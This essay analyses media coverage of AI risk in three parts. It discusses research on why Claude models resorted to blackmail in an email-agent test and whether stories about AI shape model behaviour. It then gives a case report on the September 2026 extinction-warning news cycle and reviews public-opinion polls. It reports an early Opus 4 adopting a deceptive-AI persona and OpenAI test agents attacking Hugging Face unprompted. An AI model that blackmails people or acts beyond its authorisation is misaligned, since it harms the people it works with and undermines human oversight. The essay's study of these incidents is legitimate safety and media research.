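In *Teaching Claude Why*, published a year after the first headlines, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude had resorted to blackmail because its safety training had gaps, rather than because Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. At the time, nearly all the safety training consisted of chats, whereas the blackmail test put the model in charge of an email account. They hypothesised that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Claude would then treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it as it expects an AI in such a story to behave. Critics had proposed a similar explanation, that Claude was role-playing.

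Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction stories. This is a guess about where the expectations came from, and they are only one part of the explanation.

Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), presented the guess as the whole explanation. The verb "blames" does at least show that this is Anthropic's opinion, and the article says the company "thinks" so. But the article also quotes Anthropic as pointing to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which would include news stories, forum posts and research papers as well as novels. In Entman's terms, the headline changed the diagnosis of the cause from a gap the company had left in its safety training to the harm done by writers, a change that Anthropic's own wording made easy.

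Other outlets reported the good news, including The Jerusalem Post, which wrote that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards had "ceased engaging in blackmail" in tests. This claim deserves as much scrutiny as the earlier reports of blackmail. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero on blackmail but misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. The later models' perfect scores are better evidence of a real improvement, although newer models may have read about the blackmail test.

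### Do stories shape models?

The claim that stories led Claude to blackmail needs evidence that stories about AIs behaving badly cause bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues mostly found that stories about AIs behaving well reduce it. They trained a model on such stories, written by a language model, and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Smaller experiments suggested that the stories accounted for some of the drop.

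This shows that stories can change a model's behaviour, but not that stories caused the original problem, because a fix can work without reversing the cause. Training on text that wasn't fiction also worked well. A small set of conversations in which Claude advises people who face ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour from 22 percent to about 1 percent on average across three tests, including the blackmail test.

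One result does fit the idea that Claude was playing a part. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though the rate was still quite high when it was called Claude. Perhaps safety training had shaped how the model plays a character called Claude more than how it plays other characters.

To test whether bad text does harm, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). One version learned from ordinary web text. Two others also got millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction. For a fourth version,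 the researchers filtered out most text about AI, including text about villains such as HAL.

Each model then answered thousands of questions with two options, one good and one bad. The artificial documents described situations like those in only some of the questions. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option.

| Training text | Questions that the documents covered | Other questions |
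|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With added text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |

Adding good text had a large effect, even on questions that the text didn't cover. Adding bad text had a small effect, and only on questions for which the model had essentially seen someone choose the bad answer. Even then, the model chose the bad option 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a model choosing at random. After further training of the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model with the added bad text chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did. The model with the added good text still did better than the ordinary one after this training, choosing the bad option 9 percent of the time compared with 34 percent when the researchers told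 both to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The last row of the table is the best evidence for Anthropic's belief. Removing most text about AI made the models choose the bad option less often on both sets of questions, which suggests that some of that text makes models more likely to choose it. But the filter removed novels, news and safety research together, so nobody can tell which of them was responsible. The questions also tested only which of two answers a small model picks, not whether an agent would write a threatening email.

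Kutasov et al. and Tice et al. agree that text about well-behaved AI improves models. Neither group separately tested how existing science fiction affects a model.

In an earlier case, the likely cause was nonfiction. Anthropic reported in the system card that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own studies. This probably happened because the model had trained on transcripts Anthropic had published from that study.

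## Case report: the extinction warnings of September 2026

The warnings of human extinction that filled the news in September 2026 consisted mostly of what people in the AI industry believed. Reporters who doubted them therefore had much less to check than with the blackmail headlines, which were based on a test they could look up.

### From a resignation to the White House

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In the first of seven posts, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person.) *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes another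 post, in which Coxon claimed that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He also denied that this was a marketing stunt.

By the next morning, current Anthropic employees were publicly agreeing with Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

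Politicians followed within about two days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a long essay arguing that companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

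*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies to the essay. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m. Eastern time, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it "the right path forward" at 7 p.m. that day. Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

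The story led NBC's *Today* on Monday 14 September. The presenter Savannah Guthrie began with "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that leading AI developers were "saying humanity itself is at risk". The quotation comes from a Fox News opinion column, *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026), which accuses the networks of scaremongering.

President Donald Trump responded the same day. The Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) quotes a post in which he called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a "HOAX". He described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy". RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026) reproduces another post, in which he mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities".

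Trump added the marching robots. Coxon had written about systems that could "hack anything", and Amodei about a network of hijacked computers. Trump was rebutting something closer to *The Terminator*, which is easier to ridicule than a botnet. Some of his opponents on the left did the same. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) illustrates its attack on the warnings with a still of Arnold Schwarzenegger from *Terminator 2*.

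On Tuesday 15 September, ABC's evening news opened with Trump "rejecting the new and dire warnings about AI". Two weeks later he held a press briefing with AI executives outside the White House while Amodei looked on.

### Very little new information

Most of what people heard that week was old. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety since then. The Hugging Face attack had been in the news since July. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball recounts that when CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the recent hack. Ball thought this answer needed no inside knowledge and that he could have made up the same story himself.

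The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes a post in which Coxon wrote that executives "express fear privately" but choose more sensible-sounding words for the press. An outsider couldn't have checked this, but once Hubinger and the others had replied, there was good evidence that at least some of the people building AI hold the belief Coxon described.

That isn't evidence that the belief is true. Agreement among several insiders is also weaker evidence than agreement among several independent experts, because insiders have often read the same things. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that many of Anthropic's leaders read it or write on it, and the forum has promoted worries about superintelligence for years. Insiders may share a belief because they have all seen good arguments for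 it, but the number who agree doesn't show whether that is the reason.

Most of the new facts that week concerned what companies would do. OpenAI postponed its share offering. Anthropic promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that this would include offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called the access a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would provide it too. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence should also count as news, because it came from the person whose job is to produce one.

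### What happened to "over 10 percent"

Hubinger's estimate was the most quotable part of the exchange. In his post, he presented it as his own view, using the word "personally", and stated the period it covered. Coxon had given no probability and had referred to a different period, but as the two statements spread together, people began to conflate them.

| Version | Probability | Period | Whose view |
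|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post, 8 September | None ("could") | By the end of the decade | "The people building AI" |
| Hubinger's post, by 9 September | Over 10% | Within the next decade | His own |
| paddo's summary, 13 September | Over 10% | "This decade" | Anthropic's alignment lead |
| Ball's opening, 14 September | At least 10% | In the next decade | Someone in the industry |
| ABC's evening news, 15 September | Over 10% | "In a decade" | "A former AI researcher" |

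Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036, while Coxon's "this decade" ends around 2030. A summary that attaches Hubinger's probability to Coxon's deadline shortens the period it covers from ten years to about four.

ABC's version, which Fox News quotes, left out the word "personally" and attributed the estimate to a former researcher. Viewers would naturally take this to mean Coxon, whose resignation had started the story, but the estimate came from Hubinger, who was still in charge of the relevant research. The misattribution made it sound like the opinion of a disillusioned ex-employee.

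The wording around the number also changed. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to have a plan. Stanciuc, who is otherwise careful and reminds readers that the figure is a personal estimate, paraphrased this as "not on a path to finding one".

Some changes made the story less frightening. *Gambling with our lives* (Associated Press, 2026) changed "the people building AI" to "some" of those working on it, and "kill us all" to "threaten human life". Kasperson and colleagues call this kind of softening attenuation. It may have been a reasonable correction, since Coxon could hardly speak for everyone who builds AI. Fortune's headline for the same report contained an error. It said Coxon quit over "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", although he spent most of those years at another lab.

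Berkowitz's account of Amodei's essay also left out details. Amodei worried that "in 6–12 months" a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would be a catastrophe but very different from extinction. Berkowitz gave only the lower end of the time range, writing that a takeover "could be as soon as six months from now", and listed it among "doom scenarios".

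Ball complained that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number, which seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air". That is a little unfair to Hubinger, who presented the number as an opinion. Forecasters sometimes put numbers on events that have never happened, for example by estimating the chance of each step and multiplying. But readers can't tell from a post whether someone did this or just felt that 10 percent was about right, and they should trust the two kinds of number differently.

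### Why this post spread

Coxon's post reached far more people than earlier resignations over AI safety. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, reported that it drew more than 150 million views within two days.

| Post | Views | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Total given in September 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million | After 48 hours | Lichtenberg |
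| Coxon leaves Anthropic | More than 100 million | Overnight | Associated Press |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic | More than 150 million | 10 September | Forlini |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic | 169 million | 13 September | paddo |

These figures measure views rather than readers, and someone who scrolls past the post three times may add three. The Associated Press wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million "people", which is probably too high for that first night.

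Leike and Sharma were also insiders, and both were more senior than Coxon, so insider status alone does not explain the difference. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers and now has a Nobel Prize, was more eminent than any of them. Leike had also already written a short line that newspapers liked, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Coxon was blunter, though, and specified who would die and when, while Sharma had warned only that "the world is in peril".

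Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society, told Ball that the posts by Coxon and Hubinger got huge coverage "because these kinds of things always do". Sharma drew a million views, which suggests that such things don't always get that much coverage.

Paddo thinks the difference was that colleagues confirmed the story. After earlier resignations, the companies' staff had mostly kept quiet, so readers had only the word of the person who had resigned. This time the head of alignment research endorsed the claim and attached a number to it. The explanation is plausible, but the post was already spreading when the replies arrived, and Anthropic's researchers may have felt obliged to comment because so many people were reading it.

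The Hugging Face attack probably strengthened the public reaction to the warnings. Forlini thought it gave people a "tangible example" of AI going rogue, and also linked the reaction to worries about data centres and jobs. The attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody, but it had high signal value, in Kasperson and colleagues' terms. A resignation over safety means more to people who have just read about such an incident.

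Coxon's publicity was also well prepared. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before the thread appeared. He gave television interviews soon afterwards, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. X's recommendation system, which chooses many of the posts people see, must have played some part, though outsiders can't easily tell how large a part.

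Politics then kept the story in the news. The American midterm elections were less than two months away, and data centres were unpopular. Trump's posts gave broadcasters a conflict between a president and the heads of the biggest AI companies, which is easier to report than a dispute about alignment. Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had recast the safety debate in "starkly personal terms".

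So many things happened at once that nobody can say how much each contributed. A similar resignation in a quiet month, with colleagues who agree but no recent incident, would be a useful comparison.

### A warning that may also sell

Coxon probably meant what he wrote. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he told Axios he had resigned two months before his stock would have vested. He also said he was leaving the industry altogether. The claim about his stock is his own account, and Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, objects that he had already made "a small fortune", but he could still have given up more money by leaving when he did. Even Ball, who thinks the warnings are fantasies, believes that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith.

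The executives are harder to judge, because they had more to gain. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had been preparing to sell shares. The case against the executives is that investors pay for powerful technology, and warning that a technology could end civilisation makes it sound powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, remarks that AI able to do that "can surely handle some work emails". Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype".

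The events fit poorly with the theory that the warnings were an advertising campaign by the companies. They began with a man telling the public that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. According to paddo, Anthropic's official response was to praise its own safeguards. OpenAI then postponed the share offering that the warnings were supposedly meant to promote. Altman cited safety work, though he may have had other reasons too.

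The companies' advertising supports the same conclusion. Serazio, a professor of communication, studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and reports themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. He cites advertisements in which AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. The companies apparently think that help with everyday tasks appeals to customers more than warnings of extinction do, though investors might want something different.

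Serazio makes a more careful claim than most. He says the warnings work as a sales pitch "intentional or not", and that a risk can be real and still be good advertising. This is surely possible, and evidence about motives can't refute it because the claim is about the audience. Testing it would require finding out whether people who have read such a warning become keener to buy AI or invest in it, and whether they also become keener to ban it.

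A second commercial motive, less to do with selling, is that a company in first place might like a rule that slows everybody down. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Anthropic was ahead, and Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it had just had two profitable quarters and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

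In *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*, Stan (2026) reports that Trump asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. One answer is regulatory capture. Amodei's answer is that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and that limiting the pace of development requires coordination. Amodei would ask for rules under either explanation, so the fact that he does isn't evidence for one over the other.

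David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed a better test. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know the warnings were a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". Bode wrote on 24 September that nobody was slowing down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards the principles it proposed for AI legislation. Sacks had asked for a slowdown, though, so whether these steps pass his test depends on how much they slowed Anthropic down.

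### Attention and blame

Jacobin complains that the "extinction fantasy" distracts people from damage AI is already doing. Ball cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks such claims may create a convenient smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Tenbarge lists pollution, fake nude pictures and disinformation among the things people should be discussing instead. If they are right, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about these harms, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not find such a drop.

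Ball also objects that the news misdirected blame. Many reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", which he compares to describing "some silicon serial killer". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said OpenAI "did not have proper security measures in place", pointing out that it had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

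These are the loss-of-control and careless-company frames from the imaginary bookkeeping story, applied to a real event. Ball complains that reporters and executives preferred the loss-of-control frame, in which nobody in particular had been careless. He has a point about Amodei, who in his essay describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" and warns against dismissing the incident as "the failure of one company". But Amodei also wrote that every leading company, including his own, should act as if the incident had happened to it.

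However, Mitchell's account doesn't make the incident harmless. A guard who leaves a cell unlocked is to blame for an escape, but people will still want to know why the prisoner left and what he did outside. Coxon, the loudest voice of the week, blamed two companies by name rather than the machines, and he argued, in part, that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

### Panic, and what reporters failed to ask

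The Fox News column describes the affair as a media panic in which networks offered "forecasts, not facts". Alarming stories do attract readers. Freethink cites a Guardian journalist who said in 2023 that an article on the worst AI might do had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best. But a column that collects frightening broadcasts can't show how typical they were.

The affair also does not fit the idea of a moral panic well, because the supposed villains were among those raising the alarm, and the president denounced the alarm within a week. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry soon split over whether to slow down.

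The evidence is stronger that interviewers did not press their guests hard. Linehan (2026) wrote in the Irish Times media column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Forlini complained that Coxon's warning gave people no idea what to do. Ball wanted someone at CNN to say "That's all you've got?" in response to the hacking example.

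Much of the early coverage also didn't say how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Tenbarge reports about six weeks, or at most a few months. Bode and paddo both say four months, but paddo also says Coxon joined in July, which would make it about two. Whichever is right, he had seen much less of Anthropic than "three years at both" companies suggests, and his job was to make models more capable, not to study their safety. This doesn't undermine what he said about OpenAI, where he had spent most of his career, or what Hubinger said about Anthropic.

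Some of the press criticism was itself overstated. Bode writes that reporters had told the public that software "had gained human-level awareness" and was about to kill everybody, and he describes Coxon's main concern as software having "gone sentient". The posts that news outlets quoted are about power and speed and don't mention sentience, which an AI system wouldn't need to be dangerous. Bode is right that Coxon offered no evidence of imminent extinction, but he replaces Coxon's claim with one from science fiction, much as Trump did. Journalists also chose labels that judged Coxon in advance. According to Bode, the New York Times presented the resignation as a "rebellion", and The Information called Coxon a doomsayer in its headline, *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*.

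### Campaigns and their funders

Some people thought the story had spread too fast to be spontaneous. Welborn (2026), in *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, passed on an editorial from the site Issues & Insights, which argued that in public relations "there are no accidents". According to the editorial, somebody must be behind any subject that suddenly becomes popular, so the alarm "can't be organic".

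By that reasoning, nothing could ever go viral unaided. There was some organisation, though. Besides the Wall Street Journal interview, paddo notes that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared Coxon's thread within 15 minutes. This looks like a press embargo, in which reporters get a story early and agree to hold it until a set time. Companies and universities use embargoes for ordinary announcements. This evidence shows that Coxon planned his exit, perhaps with help, but not that anyone planned Hubinger's reply, Amodei's essay or the reaction of politicians from both parties.

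Musk fits especially poorly with the theory that the executives had always been working together. Berkowitz was struck that Musk agreed with Amodei, because he "had pointedly not joined previous industry-wide calls" for a slowdown. But Musk did sign the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models, as Serazio mentions. His support in 2026 may have been less surprising than it seemed, though he had been running an AI company that competed hard in the meantime.

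The evidence of money behind the general message is better. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of "AI panic" coverage, wrote the Freethink essay before the September wave. She writes that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety through think tanks, research grants and scholarships. The biggest funders she names are the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn and the former billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

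Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to say who funds the people they quote. That is good advice, and it would help readers judge an advocacy group's press release. But much of this money funds research, and a grant to a think tank in one year is weak evidence about why a post went viral in another. Critics also claimed to have traced links between safety-advocacy fellowships and the September publicity. paddo found the evidence for these links weaker than the evidence of an embargo, though nobody had answered the critics' claims.

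Companies that sell AI pay for a more cheerful message, putting what Serazio calls "mountains of money" into television commercials that present AI as a helpful part of daily life. He gives no total, so we can't tell from these accounts which side spends more. Grants mostly reach researchers and advocates, who may then persuade a reporter or a senator, while the commercials reach television viewers directly.

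Anthropic sells Claude and also employs Hubinger, who told the public that AI has a better than one in ten chance of killing everyone.

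## Surveys: fears, trust and viewing habits

Pollsters questioned Americans about AI at least five times in the three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Most of the answers were gloomy, as they had been earlier in the year, but how gloomy they look depends heavily on the question. A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether the news, films or something else made people gloomy.

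### What Americans say

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. The share was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. Another 8 percent said AI was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 27 percent thought the pace was about right.

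People can want AI to slow down for many reasons. In the same poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The 64 percent must include people who fear for humanity, people who fear for their jobs and people who simply feel somewhat overwhelmed by AI.

Quinnipiac University asked respondents, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 38 percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, and 25 percent not so concerned or not concerned at all. The sample was 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Agency's Turkish news report *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden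 endişe duyuyor* (2026).

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. A public that had taken its fears straight from *The Terminator* would probably have worried more about the agents. In the question about survival, Quinnipiac didn't specify how the threat would come about, so some of the 73 percent may have been thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot.

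Surveys by different polling firms in different months found similar answers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys carried out between March and October 2026. In every one, more people viewed AI negatively than positively.

The size of the gap varied with the answers offered. The Pew Research Center, which questioned 3,488 adults in June, offered a middle answer between concern and excitement, and 37 percent chose it. Another 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In March, Quinnipiac had asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34 percent said more good. A headline writer could cite a respectable survey to report either that a third of Americans are optimistic about AI or that fewer than one in ten are.

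The middle answer probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because people can expect a technology to do more good than harm without being excited about it, as most do with dishwashers.

Roser left out polls that recruit volunteers online, and gave an example of how they can mislead. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed. Careless or joking answers distort results most when few people sincerely hold a view, so volunteer polls are a poor way to measure how many people are certain that AI will kill everyone.

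The AP-NORC poll recruited its respondents randomly and has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. That margin accounts for chance differences in who was sampled, but not for question wording, which can affect the results far more.

### Concerned, likely, important

In a YouGov poll, 41 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of those voters, 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues.

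| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival | 73% |
| YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Jain | AI is one of the two most important issues | 6% |

The answers in this table don't necessarily contradict each other. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, which is why people insure their houses against fire without expecting one. Quinnipiac's wording also set a low bar, because "could" and "potentially" both allow for a small chance.

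YouGov's lower figure is more surprising because "a technology" includes nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. That broader scope alone should have raised the figure. The word "will" probably discouraged some respondents, but naming AI may also have reminded people in the Quinnipiac poll of recent news. YouGov also draws its respondents from a volunteer panel, so the 32-point gap does not isolate the effect of the verb. Measuring that effect would require randomly assigning the two wordings to people in the same survey.

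Reports of these polls tend to restate one kind of answer as another. Roser quotes Quinnipiac's question in full, then writes that 73 percent "believe there is a risk". This is fair, since someone concerned about a threat presumably thinks it exists, but a reader could take it for a judgment about probability. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which covers a different September poll, mentions a "moderate risk" under the headline but not in it.

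Jain's title understates one finding and overstates another. It describes voters who called extinction likely as thinking AI "could" end humanity, and voters who left AI out of their top two issues as people who "don't care". A voter with a sick child and a rent increase may care about AI and still not rank it in the top two.

Jain reports that 25 percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. That is roughly a third of the 6 percent who ranked AI as a top issue, so people in that group were perhaps only slightly more likely than other voters to expect AI to end humanity. The percentages are rounded and the group is small, so the real difference could be larger. Still, many of the voters in that group must have been thinking of something else, such as jobs or data centres.

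People who expect human extinction but rank it below the price of groceries as a concern may think it is far off, or that no politician can prevent it. They may also not quite mean it, since telling a pollster that humanity is likely to die out doesn't commit them to anything. A pollster could separate these explanations by asking the same people when they expect extinction, how likely they think it is, and what they would give up to reduce the danger.

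The two kinds of question also suit different theories: the 6 percent who named AI as a top issue are the relevant figure for agenda setting, while the 73 percent who were concerned are more relevant to the social amplification of risk. How many people call AI important also depends on how the question is asked. Keeping AI under human control rated very highly when AP-NORC let people call as many government priorities important as they liked, whereas respondents in Jain's survey had to weigh AI against every other issue.

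Answers also differ depending on whether a question is about society or about oneself. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American citizens between 17 February and 20 March, and 41 percent of those with a job worried that they would lose it or some of their hours to AI. People know their own workplace first-hand but rely on the news for the national economy, so if coverage affects fears about work, the effect may show up more in answers to the national question.

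### Distrust of companies and politicians

Most respondents to Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Forty-five percent had none, 29 percent had not much, 21 percent had some and 3 percent had a lot.

These leaders had just been warning the public about their own products. If 74 percent of the sample have little or no trust in the leaders and 73 percent are concerned about human survival, at least 47 percent must have given both answers. These people are afraid even though their distrust might have led them to dismiss the warnings as advertising, as many commentators did. They may distrust the executives because the executives keep building something they themselves call dangerous. They may also have been worried long before any executive spoke.

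Distrust has not stopped people from using AI. In the summary of its March poll, Quinnipiac noted that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured.

Politicians do only a little better. According to Labow, 31 percent of adults approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans and 39 percent said neither could do a good job. The answers about Trump probably reflect loyalty to him as much as opinions about AI.

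Despite this, people want rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The word "independent" may have helped, because it suggests that neither the companies nor the parties would be in charge. Support might have been lower if the question had also mentioned the financial cost or China, whose progress Trump gives as a reason not to slow down.

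When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, 47 percent wanted them to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), another September poll showed that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. That fits Quinnipiac's result, but 30 percent is a large share for an option that would have shut down much of the industry's research.

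The gap between the parties varies between polls. In Pew's June survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a difference of only seven points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from 18 to 21 September. Trump had called the danger a hoax four days before that poll began.

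These two surveys cannot show whether Republicans followed their president, because the questions were different. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while YouGov asked how serious the risks were. A Republican who finds AI unexciting and its risks moderate would count as pessimistic in Pew's survey but not in YouGov's, without having changed any opinion. To detect a change, pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after.

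### What people mean by AI

Respondents to these surveys may not all mean the same thing by "AI". In the British survey on eight stories about AI, Cave and colleagues found that 42 percent of people could give a plausible definition of the term, while 25 percent thought it meant robots. That was before ChatGPT, and the proportions have surely changed.

A general question about AI forces people to average their views of its uses, though they may dislike one and be happy with another. Surveys can avoid this by asking about particular uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) describes a survey of 3,513 British residents in November 2024 that covered eight uses.

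Defining AI at the start of a survey may not make much difference to the answers. When Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested their questions for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* on 1,300 Americans, those who saw a definition of AI answered much like those who didn't. Still, survey years are harder to compare when only some include a definition. Pew's 2021 survey described AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, while the 2026 version simply said "artificial intelligence (AI)", a change Roser notes. Concern outweighed excitement by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026, and a small part of that increase could be due to the missing description.

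For the main study, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. They asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind and sorted the answers into groups that could overlap.

| Country | Worrying | Exciting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 9% |
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 9% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 11% |
| United States | 30% | 15% | 7% |
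| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 14% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 19% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 11% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 18% |

South Koreans were the least excited of all, which counts against the idea of a fearful West that these results seem at first to support. Many of them described AI as a convenience that checks the gas or the contents of the fridge, an image that resembles neither the Terminator nor Astro Boy. The three poorest countries were also the three most excited, so wealth divides the countries about as well as geography does.

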